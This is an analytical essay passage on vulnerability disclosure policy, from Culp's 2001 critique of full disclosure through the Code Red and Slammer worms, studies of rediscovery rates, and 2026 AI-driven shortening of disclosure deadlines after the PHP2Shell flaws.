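The studies of patch times and share prices measure pressure on vendors, but not what attackers do with the details in the meantime. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote about that in an essay of October 2001. Over the previous year, five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) had spread through computers running Windows, Linux and Solaris and, by his estimate, done billions of dollars of damage. Culp called the worms' writers criminals but said they had needed help, and that "we in the security community gave it to them".

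### Culp's charge and the replies

Culp argued that researchers had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every one of the flaws, and that the worms used the same techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code. He wrote that such instructions were of no use to administrators, who protect a machine by installing a patch or changing a setting, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that the instructions did not frighten users into action, since vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed them.

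The old patches both support and weaken Culp's case. If a vendor has already released a patch, publishing an exploit can't make the vendor work faster, so the main argument for full disclosure doesn't apply. But the patch itself can reveal the flaw, and a worm writer with a year to study it has little need for instructions from Bugtraq, which weakens the case for secrecy. Culp conceded that vendors had to make patching easier and that skilled people would go on writing worms even if researchers kept quiet. He hoped at least to stop relative novices from doing so.

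Some security companies took Culp's side. In eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* (2001), Vincent Weafer of Symantec said he fully agreed with Culp's essay. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that there really was a fire, because the flaws existed whether or not anyone described them. Schneier also wrote that far fewer flaws now came to light through surprise attacks than before full disclosure became normal, but he gave no figures.

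Jericho questioned the order of events because, in his experience, an exploit passed from its writer to a few friends, then to a wider circle of hackers, and only then to Bugtraq. If he is right, a worm that resembles a published exploit may come from someone who had the code before it was published.

Richard Forno, a security consultant, attacked the industry group that Microsoft was forming to restrict the publication of vulnerability details in The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability*. He wrote that administrators had used information from eEye, the company that found the flaw behind Code Red, to protect their networks well before Microsoft or CERT dealt with the problem. The timeline in *Cases Study* (Crandall, Gerhart and Hogle, 2002) contradicts him about the flaw, dating Microsoft's patch to the same day as eEye's announcement and CERT's advisory to the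 next day. Forno may have been right about the worm, which eEye began to analyse on 13 July 2001, six days before CERT issued its warning.

### Code Red

The Code Red worm used a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server. According to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001), eEye told Microsoft about the flaw in May 2001 and waited for a patch. On 18 June, with the patch available, eEye's Marc Maiffret posted the details to Bugtraq. His post, *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow* (Maiffret, 2001), gave the form of the request that crashed the server and explained how to fill the server's memory so that the overwritten address would point to the attacker's instructions. He promised a sample exploit within a few days.

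eEye never released it. Ryan Russell (2002) of SecurityFocus, correcting a colleague on a mailing list, wrote that the company had changed its mind and had stopped publishing exploits with its advisories from then on. But another person did publish one. Greene (2001), in *IIS buffer-overrun attack has been scripted*, reported that a Japanese enthusiast called HighSpeed Junkie released a working attack script on 21 June, which appeared on a Windows security mailing list six days later.

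The worm followed on 12 July. CAIDA, a research centre that measures Internet traffic, found that the first version spread slowly because every infected machine worked through the same list of addresses. On 19 July a second version, which differed only in how it chose addresses, infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. The patch had been available for a month by then, much less than the year that Culp mentioned. Crandall and colleagues' timeline cites a CAIDA survey of 31 July in which nearly a third of the infected machines were still unpatched.

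Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation blamed eEye for publishing too much. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, Maiffret (2001) answered that Code Red was an almost identical copy of an earlier worm for a different IIS flaw, and that its author could adapt that worm without eEye's help. He added that HighSpeed Junkie's script used a technique far beyond anything in the advisory. Russell agreed that anyone able to follow eEye's technical hints could have managed without them. Both men had reasons to defend publication, since Maiffret's company was being criticized and Russell's company ran Bugtraq. But the script existed before the worm, so Culp was right that attackers could find full instructions in public, even if eEye did not supply them.

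Maiffret also cited the earlier worm as evidence that secrecy is dangerous. He wrote that it exploited a flaw that nobody had published and that Microsoft had patched silently, so makers of intrusion detectors did not know what to look for. His account is doubtful, because PCWorld reported that Microsoft had released a patch for that flaw in June 1999.

But Tim Toole, who had helped find the earlier worm at Sandia National Laboratories, told PCWorld he thought Code Red's author had a tested worm ready and was waiting for someone to announce a new hole. If so, the announcement mattered more than the technical details, and Microsoft's own bulletin would have served the same purpose. Maiffret claimed that most of the hackers he knew had automated tools that compared a patch with the files it replaced, and could locate an overflow from the patch alone. Withholding eEye's details might have delayed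 Code Red, but probably not for long.

Smith also objected to eEye's detailed analysis of the first version of the worm because he thought it had helped somebody write the second, which did far more damage. The change was tiny, and whoever made it could have noticed without help that the worm was spreading poorly. Nobody identified the second version's author, so the accusation remains unproved.

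### SQL Slammer

The link between published code and a worm is much clearer for SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server on 25 January 2003. David Litchfield of the British company NGSSoftware had found the flaw in May 2002 while testing a bank's systems. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recalls that he sent Microsoft an exploit and that the company agreed to let him discuss the flaw at that summer's Black Hat conference. Microsoft released its patch in July. Litchfield demonstrated his exploit in August and warned that the flaw could lead to the next big worm.

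Four days after the outbreak, Litchfield (2003) confirmed in a message to Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his code as a template. The worm overwrote the return address with the same value and had the same eight filler instructions in the same place. Litchfield estimated that copying it saved the author about 20 minutes, since whoever wrote the rest of the worm clearly knew how to write such exploits.

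Litchfield had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but a skilled attacker could plausibly have done the work alone in the six months between the patch and the worm. However, his estimate leaves out the possibility that a public demonstration at a well-known conference drew the attention of the worm's author to this flaw among the many that Microsoft patched that year.

Litchfield had published the code to show that administrators should install the patch "at all costs", but it seems to have persuaded few of them. From his work testing companies' defences, he guessed that nine in ten SQL Servers were unpatched before Slammer and only one in ten afterwards. His figures are rough, but they support Culp's view that exploit code does not get users to patch. The worm got them to patch, after it had disrupted systems that included an emergency telephone service in Washington state.

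In January Litchfield wrote that he was undecided about publishing code again and feared that a future worm could kill someone. He told eWeek that more than 100 people had replied to his message and all had asked him to continue (*Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions*). Bugtraq readers were the people best able to use his code for defence, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what other victims wanted. By 6 February he had concluded that publishing such code did more good than harm (OODA Loop, 2003).

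### Counting attacks

Worms are rare, and their writers choose a handful of flaws out of thousands. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured more ordinary attacks. They used traffic recorded on 14 honeypots over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database, searched the traffic for the known signature of an attack on each, and found attacks on only 44.

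Because the recordings were complete, the researchers could look back and count attacks on flaws that were still secret at the time. In the simple averages, secret flaws attracted 0.55 attacks per machine per day, published flaws without a patch 0.45, and patched flaws 0.07. The high figure for secret flaws comes mainly from the first five days of recording, when they attracted 2.38 attacks a day. Without those days, the average for secret flaws falls to about 0.16, while that for published flaws is about 0.48. The averages seem to support Schneier strongly only if those days are included, since only then do attackers seem to have used secret flaws at least as much as published ones.

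That difference could reverse a conclusion about policy. Given the patch times in Arora and Krishnan's study of vendors, instant publication reduces total damage only if attackers do at least 44% as much damage per day through a secret flaw as through a published one. If damage is measured by the number of attacks, the ratio is above 100% when the first five days are counted and about a third when they are excluded. The sample also makes secret flaws look more dangerous than they generally are, because it contains only those that later became public.

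Arora and colleagues also compared how attacks on the different groups changed from one period to the next. They report that publication adds 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and that a patch for an already public flaw removes 0.48. Both figures contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but they counted this fall as a rise. With the error corrected, publication adds only about 0.25 attacks a day and the patch makes almost no difference. The remaining effect depends on the same unusual five days in November 2002.

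Their regressions avoid this mistake. One compares attacks on each flaw over time and finds about 0.11 more attacks per day after publication, which is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, and another 0.17 after the patch. Another regression accounts for the time since publication and since the patch. It finds that attacks jump at publication and then decline, that a patch for a public flaw reduces them, and that a patch for a secret flaw sets off a burst of new attacks. All the methods find that publication increases attacks, but they give different results for the size of the increase and for whether a patch helps.

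The timing of first attacks supports Maiffret's claim that attackers learn from patches. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if the announcement came with a patch, and 40 days after if it did not. Flaws that vendors patch at once may differ in other ways, though, and a patch still protects everyone who installs it.

This evidence does not settle the dispute over exploit code. Arora and colleagues recorded whether an exploit was available for each flaw and found no significant effect, but their model could estimate that effect from only one flaw. They also counted written explanations without code as exploits. The honeypots recorded attempted attacks, not successful break-ins or losses, and missed attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

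*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers released through full disclosure with flaws released through more limited channels. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, made attacks spread faster and increased the share of target systems attacked. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers with many to choose from preferred the ones that took the least work to exploit.

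According to a class summary of the study from Temple University, full disclosure did not change the total number of attacks, but it made them happen earlier and over a shorter period. Earlier attacks can do more harm because fewer users have installed the patch. The study compared ways of disclosing flaws, so it can't separate the effect of publishing exploit code from that of publishing a detailed description. Researchers may also have chosen full disclosure more often for flaws that criminals were already using, which would exaggerate its effect.

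### How often two people find the same flaw

Earlier attacks count as a harm of publication only if attackers would otherwise have learned of the flaw later. This point is central to the security engineer Eric Rescorla's case against searching for flaws at all. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) explains that attackers can use a bug found by a well-meaning researcher only if they rediscover it or someone discloses it. Rescorla's data did not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. If so, each repair hardly reduces the number left to find, and Rescorla saw little benefit to weigh against the harm of disclosure.

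Critics objected to Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery was rare. Christopher Cramer (2004) pointed out on Bugtraq that Rescorla had inferred a rate close to zero from the huge number of bugs in software and the small number that people find. Thor Simon, another engineer, replied that in his experience the bugs he found were the ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla granted that the question was open and needed more study.

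An invented example shows why Simon's objection matters. Suppose a program contains 10,000 flaws and attackers find 100 of them a year. If all flaws are equally hard to find, attackers have a 1% chance of finding any particular one this year. Now suppose that 500 of the flaws are much easier to find than the rest and account for 90 of the attackers' 100 discoveries. Their chance of finding any particular easy flaw is now 18%. Researchers mostly find easy flaws too, so the flaws they keep secret are the ones attackers are most likely to find.

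Andy Ozment found that Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder just under 8% of the time, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). This count leaves out anyone who found a flaw but did not report it, including nearly all attackers.

In 2017 two groups published estimates of how often more than one party finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the think tank RAND obtained a private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to vendors, and checked how many of those flaws other people had since made public. CyberScoop gives their figures as 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average a flaw survived for 6.9 years before becoming public. Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and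 found that two different parties had reported 12.7% of them overall.

| Source of estimate | Flaws examined | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla, 2004 | None directly | Assumption from the large number of bugs | Close to zero |
| Ozment, 2005 | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Microsoft credits more than one finder | Just under 8% |
| RAND, 2017 | A private stock of exploits, 2002–2016 | Someone else makes the flaw public | 5.7% in a year |
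| Herr and colleagues, 2017 | Reports to four software projects | Two different parties report the flaw | 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper gave higher rates, and The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported them as 15% to 20% within a year. The revision that October lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Many of Chrome's duplicate reports had come from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

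The two 2017 studies differ partly because they sample different flaws. RAND's come from a private stock, whose owners keep exploits that are valuable and likely to last. Herr and colleagues' include flaws in Chrome and Firefox, where many researchers, often hoping for a reward, search the same code at the same time. The studies also count different events. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's data are few and possibly unusual, and that they show how often a flaw becomes public, which is not quite what worries critics of secrecy. Neither study counts flaws that an attacker finds and keeps for his own use, so both counts may be too low.

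Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the estimates. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so at least 6% of Chrome flaws were rediscovered within a month, compared with less than 1% within three months in RAND's data. This early clustering is partly a result of the method, because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

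RAND's 90-day figure corresponds to a rediscovery chance of about 0.01% a day. At that rate, in the worked example for the economic models, a deadline of about 100 days did better than a 30-day deadline or permanent secrecy. Chrome's first-month figure corresponds to about 0.2% a day, which favours a much shorter deadline. Neither rate supports permanent secrecy or instant publication, as long as vendors respond to deadlines the way the example assumes.

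A low rate of rediscovery can mean that flaws are plentiful, as LeBlanc's remarks suggested, so repairing one gives little protection. Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017) noted in a joint presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that it can also mean that flaws are hard to find. If they are scarce too, each repair removes a larger share of the flaws that attackers could find.

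### Rediscovery with shared AI models

All these estimates cover searches by people and by testing tools from 2017 or earlier. Attackers and defenders can now search with many of the same AI models, and Chrome's records suggest that this may lead them to the same flaws more often. ClusterFuzz repeatedly reported the same flaws in Chrome. Herr and colleagues removed these duplicates because every report came from one company's system, but they would have counted as rediscoveries if a criminal group had been running the same system.

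If a model has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw in each search, and ten groups each search once with independent results, the chance that at least one group finds the flaw is 89%. Real searches with the same model are not independent, because the model may miss the same flaw every time. The rate of rediscovery could therefore rise sharply for flaws that models find easily and hardly change for others. Defenders who search first and repair what they find would also leave fewer easy flaws for attackers. The figures from 2017 are therefore a poor guide to the present rate, which is probably higher for widely used code.

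AI also weakens Culp's proposal to publish the patch but withhold the instructions for exploiting the flaw. The hackers Maiffret described in 2001 needed skill to turn a patch into an exploit. An AI model that can do this gives the same ability to the relative novices Culp wanted to stop. Withholding exploit code then protects users for less time after the patch is released, and some organisations have already shortened their disclosure deadlines because of AI. Users who took a month to patch against Code Red, or six months against Slammer, would be protected even less by withholding the details.

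## Coordinated disclosure with deadlines, 2000 to 2026

Disclosure policies since 2000, even those with the same name, have differed mainly in who decides when the public learns of a privately reported flaw. A vendor that sets the date can wait until its patch is ready, however long that takes, but if the researcher or a third party sets it, the vendor has to work towards a deadline it does not control.

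### The policies of 2000 to 2003

Under its October 2000 policy, CERT/CC would publish a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw, or if the repair needed a change to a technical standard. A vendor could ask for more time, but CERT/CC, which didn't sell the software, made the decision. Its default is still 45 days, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the disclose.io project.

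In the same year a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote RFPolicy, a set of rules for people who report flaws directly to vendors. The vendor had five working days to answer the first message. If it stayed silent, or later broke off contact for as long, the researcher could publish. RFPolicy set no deadline for the patch, and a vendor that kept in touch and gave good reasons for delay could expect the researcher to wait. The researcher controlled the publication date, but the threat of publication put much less pressure on vendors that replied politely and worked slowly than on those that ignored reports.

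Microsoft and five security companies announced a stricter disclosure plan for researchers on 8 November 2001, a few weeks after Culp's essay. *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001) reported that members would leave exploit details and demonstration code out of their first advisory about a flaw and wait 30 days before releasing more. Because the 30 days began with the advisory, the plan restricted what researchers could say but did not limit how long a vendor could take. During that time members could share the details with the police, with one another, and with clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Levy called the group an "information cartel". Administrators who were not clients would have been excluded, like those whom Gorsuch had turned away from Zardoz.

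The plan's chief architect was Chris Wysopal, who until recently had called himself Weld Pond. At L0pht, he had argued that vendors treated researchers better if the researchers published. He told Poulsen that he wanted standards "equally stringent" for vendors and researchers. In February 2002 he and Steve Christey of MITRE submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the Internet's technical standards. They asked vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. Researchers were to allow more time if the vendor was working in good faith, and to hold back details for up to 30 days after the patch. Researchers kept the final decision, but under the draft they would use it only against a vendor that was plainly not trying. Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft within weeks, after critics objected that the IETF's job was to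 set standards for protocols, not people's conduct.

The coalition took the name Organization for Internet Safety in 2002 and published its guidelines the following year. It called 30 days a good starting point for the finder and the vendor to discuss when the patch should be ready. They were to agree on the date, so a cooperative vendor could keep asking for more time. Ian G. later warned that delay opens a negotiation, which the smaller party will lose. That warning applies better to these guidelines than to CERT/CC's rule.

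### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, because Microsoft would not commit to a patch within 60 days. The next month, members of Google's security team argued that "responsible disclosure" let vendors delay fixes indefinitely, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit for serious flaws.

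Microsoft replied two days later by renaming its policy "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The old name had implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, and Microsoft wanted to move the argument away from blame. It did not accept a deadline, so the vendor still controlled the publication date. Microsoft still asked finders to keep the details private until the patch came out. It made an exception when attacks had begun, but even then it wanted to agree with finders on what to release.

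Vendors have even more control under many bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reports. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* observes that most of these programmes let the vendor decide whether to publish at all. Paying the finder puts no pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google founded Project Zero in July 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then published the details. Vendors had reason to believe the threat to publish, because one of the world's largest companies backed the researchers and they did not need to sell their findings. After Microsoft complained in January 2015 that Google had published two days before a planned patch, the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch nearly ready, but it still decided when to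 publish.

In February 2015 Project Zero reported that vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws it had reported to them, 85% of them within 90 days. For the 73 flaws reported and fixed since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Both figures exclude flaws that were still unfixed, so they leave out the worst delays. A later review, which included unfixed flaws, found that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws the team reported from 2019 to 2021, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

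Such figures show that most large vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not how many would have taken longer without one, because Project Zero didn't promise to keep a similar group of flaws secret for comparison. A vendor that would have patched in 52 days anyway counts as a success for the policy.

Comparisons with other data suggest that deadlines affect how quickly vendors fix flaws. Microsoft took an average of four and a half months to fix privately reported flaws in 2004 and 2005, but 83 days to fix those Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. It had also spent heavily on improving its security in the intervening years, which may account for some of the difference. Vendors in the *SoK* survey had 120 days and typically used most of that time, as one would expect if they planned their work around the deadline. But that programme covers different products, some of which may be harder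 to fix.

Even if deadlines were proven to speed up fixes for these flaws, users might not benefit overall. While Project Zero was preparing its newest policy, vendors told the team that an aggressive deadline would lead them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more serious ones. If a company moves five of its ten engineers to a flaw with a deadline, it fixes that flaw sooner while other repairs wait. Project Zero's statistics would not include those delays.

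### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. One could occur when PHP ran out of its allotted memory partway through handling a request. PHP might then use data it had only half set up, which corrupted its memory.

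A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of that flaw in 2024 while fixing another bug. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the security team did not fix it then, and calls the delay "a structural failure". Every fix the team considered would have broken existing software, opened a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had yet found a practical attack, and the few developers who understood the code had other work.

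The flaw had remained unfixed for about two years as a theoretical problem when, on 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. The Foundation made the fix its top security priority that day, and the patch came out on 21 October, 71 days later. This supports Schneier's view that vendors respond to proof, though here the researchers gave the proof in private.

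It gives less support to his view of vendors' motives. The Foundation is a non-profit with few staff and had no sales to protect. Spafford's 1994 explanation, blunders and overwork, fits the Foundation's account better. PHP had also hired more people for security work by August, so proof was not the only change. A deadline in 2024 might have forced the team to choose one of its imperfect repairs, but PHP's own developers had found the flaw, and no outsider knew enough to set a deadline.

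Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported it 13 days later. Calif's and OpenAI's searches were not fully independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which helps open-source projects find and repair flaws, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes Wiz's discovery as independent. One case can't show how often rediscovery happens, but the 2017 estimates were too early to include rediscoveries of this kind.

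OpenAI and the other companies helped PHP's maintainers to prepare large website hosts and software distributors in secret. They planned to publish on Thursday 22 October, but on the Tuesday afternoon the two flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate on online forums. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes Clint Gibler of OpenAI as saying that people everywhere immediately began to hunt for the flaws and try to write exploits. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

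Two of the companies that knew the secret made things worse. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. On Wednesday morning Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in advance, published software containing it more than six hours before the official release, so attackers could study the patch before most administrators could install it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that hundreds of websites went offline that day. The Foundation had monitored the exploit code that appeared on Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

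Observers disagreed about whether coordinated disclosure had worked. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that the process had broken down "at the moment of truth". Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded nine days after the release that it had worked, since the biggest hosts had their patches in time and no wave of break-ins followed. The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, but word got out in the last two days. Immediate publication in August would have exposed every site for those ten weeks, so coordination almost certainly reduced the harm. But Whittaker also credited luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

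Some attacks began before the patch. Amazon detected exploitation before the official disclosure, and Whittaker thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI had said AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI's claim could still be true if the early attacks resulted from Tuesday's leak. If they began before the leak, secrecy was protecting users less than the coalition believed.

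Another PHP flaw became public two days after the patches, before it had a fix. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported that it would not get an emergency patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that a fix was announced on 19 November, 27 days after the flaw was published. That is faster than 71 days, but the two repairs may have differed greatly in difficulty. PHP's release that day covered seven critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*), so ten weeks of private work had not guaranteed a complete patch.

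Changing the disclosure date would not have helped sites running versions of PHP that no longer receive updates. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 Internet addresses running such versions, and an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

### OpenAI's plan and Red Hat's defence of trust

OpenAI turned its experience with PHP into a proposal for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

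1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a repair. They also use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations receive early warning so that they can adapt the patch or prepare filters that block attacks.
3. The group informs governments.
4. Once the repair and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people to install it.

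OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how many people they protect, how much time they need and whether they can keep the information secret, but maintainers would make the final decision. Each recipient would get only what its work required, which for some would include working exploit code. OpenAI expects the number of vulnerabilities it discovers to increase sharply, and it wants defenders to be ready before attackers get equally capable models.

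The proposal gives maintainers no fixed deadline. OpenAI asked others how long to wait before publication, and said the group should reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it, or slow repairs were putting users at greater risk. The plan may be enough for a well-funded maintainer that wants to fix the flaw, but it gives a reluctant one help without much of the pressure that an outside deadline creates. In PHP's case, the pressure probably came from the several companies and governments that knew about the flaw and were waiting for the patch.

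Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses and often receives such early warnings, defended the slower, private process. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argued on the company's behalf that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process driven by people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) explains that this process is still needed because, once a flaw is found, specialists have to confirm it, judge its effects, write a working fix and tell operators how to protect themselves, and they can coordinate this only with people they trust.

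The argument is strongest for software such as PHP, where a hasty repair could break millions of sites. But trust among many organisations is easy to lose, as Calif and Chainguard showed. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) complained of another case that November, in which a security company wrote about a serious flaw about six hours before the vendor's patch. An embargo is a promise to keep a flaw secret until an agreed time. Space Rogue had belonged to L0pht, which once published exploits to force Microsoft to act, but he now called an embargo "an agreement between people trying to solve a problem".

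Red Hat had earlier been less comfortable with embargoes. *The hidden costs of embargoes*, which it published in 2015, argued that open-source developers involved their communities too little in handling security and that the process should become more open.

Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, drew the opposite lesson from AI in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He used to teach his team that a confidential report was a favour because it gave them a rare insight and time to use it before attackers had it. He now thinks attackers can get the same insight by asking an AI model, so secrecy is worth much less. The hard part for both defenders and attackers is sorting real flaws from false ones.

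In October, the makers of curl, a data-transfer program included in many other products, acted on a similar view by asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on their public bug list (Bressers, 2026, *Dear Open Source Developers*). The vendor itself chose to make flaws public before it had a patch, which neither Schneier nor Culp had expected. Bressers supported the change because private reports were overwhelming open-source projects. The change saves work and has little to do with pressuring anyone.

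### Shorter deadlines from Project Zero and Anthropic

In 2021, Project Zero began waiting a further 30 days before publishing the details of a flaw if the vendor had patched it within the 90 days, so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced the end of that extra time in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not there is a patch. The 90-day period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

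The table gives the time between the patch and publication for three hypothetical vendors.

| Vendor patches on | Policy of 2021 | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Published 30 days after the patch | 70 days after | 40 days after | 10 days after |
| Day 50 | Published 30 days after the patch | 40 days after | 10 days after | 20 days before |
| Day 85 | Published 30 days after the patch | 5 days after | 25 days before | 55 days before |

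The first change gives users longer to install a patch if the vendor releases it on day 20. Under the old policy, an early patch brought publication forward by the same number of days. Now each day sooner that the vendor patches gives users another day before publication, which rewards speed better. The change hurts slow vendors, and the later steps will hurt many average ones. At the 2021 average of 52 days, a patch would arrive about three weeks after publication under the 30-day rule.

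Silvanovich gives several reasons. AI has made it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the private period. It has also made patches so easy to turn into exploits that defenders should assume it takes no time. Withholding details after a patch then only creates "a false sense of secrecy". The team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over extensions or over whether a repair counts as a fix. Publication will no longer depend on whether the flaw is fixed.

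The team phased in the change because vendors warned that a sudden switch would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. Some vendors might also decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. The team kept a few exceptions. It can publish early if the vendor asks or others have already revealed the details, it follows a separate Google policy for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and it may still grant rare extensions for hardware.

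Anthropic followed on 16 November with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cuts its 90-day deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. The company said it made the change because AI models can now help write repairs and because it was seeing more cases in which different parties found the same flaw, but it gave no figures for either.

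Anthropic will negotiate a longer period if the software is hard to update or the fix requires changing a technical standard. It keeps its seven-day limit for flaws under attack. It promised to send maintainers guidance and, where possible, a patch with each report, and to agree on a pace before sending many reports. The new deadlines do not cover AI-discovered flaws that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic had not named a deadline for those.

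Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it releases full technical details, although Project Zero considers such a wait meaningless. If Project Zero is right about how fast attackers can work from a patch, Anthropic's wait protects users only from attackers without good AI tools, though there may still be many of them.

Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about severity. Project Zero sets one deadline for all its reports because a flaw's severity does not affect the chance that attackers will find it. That is right about probability, but the harm also depends on what attackers can do with the flaw. In the worked example for the economic models, doubling the damage from a flaw shortens the best deadline from 43 days to about 36, which favours Anthropic's choice. Halving the cost of a patch has the same effect, and if the chance of rediscovery also doubles to 0.2% a day,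 the best deadline is about 31 days. The numbers are invented, so they don't confirm that 30 days is right, but they show that the reasons the two organisations give support a shorter deadline.

PHP is a harder test of short deadlines. Calif's report would have become public on 10 October under a 60-day deadline, 11 days before the patch, and on 10 September under a 30-day deadline. The developers had treated the flaw as their top priority since the first day, so an earlier deadline might not have produced a patch much sooner. A strict 30-day rule could have left most of the world's websites open to attack for weeks. Anthropic's exception for software that is hard to update might have covered PHP, but every such exception gives the vendor back some control over the date.

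Anthropic also has to make its deadlines believable. When it announced the new ones, it still had not published serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, although its old policy called for publication by then. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, which had not run out by early December. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors who saw one deadline pass without publication have less reason to hurry for the next.

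### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery for which an ordinary disclosure deadline would make little sense. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they wrote that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. They had told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are keeping their methods secret. They said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

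A vendor can patch a faulty program, but a weak algorithm may be part of thousands of products from different companies, which must all replace it. A deadline of 30 or 90 days would not put pressure on any single vendor and could expose everyone who had not finished replacing the algorithm. Anthropic's new policy already allows more time when a repair means changing a standard. The finders control the disclosure date here, which usually puts pressure on vendors, but they have used that control to maintain secrecy.

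Schneier had earlier objected that nobody could check vague announcements and that vendors could dismiss them. The companies partly avoided this problem by letting governments examine the evidence. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Users have to rely on officials and the two companies rather than on a vendor defending its own product.

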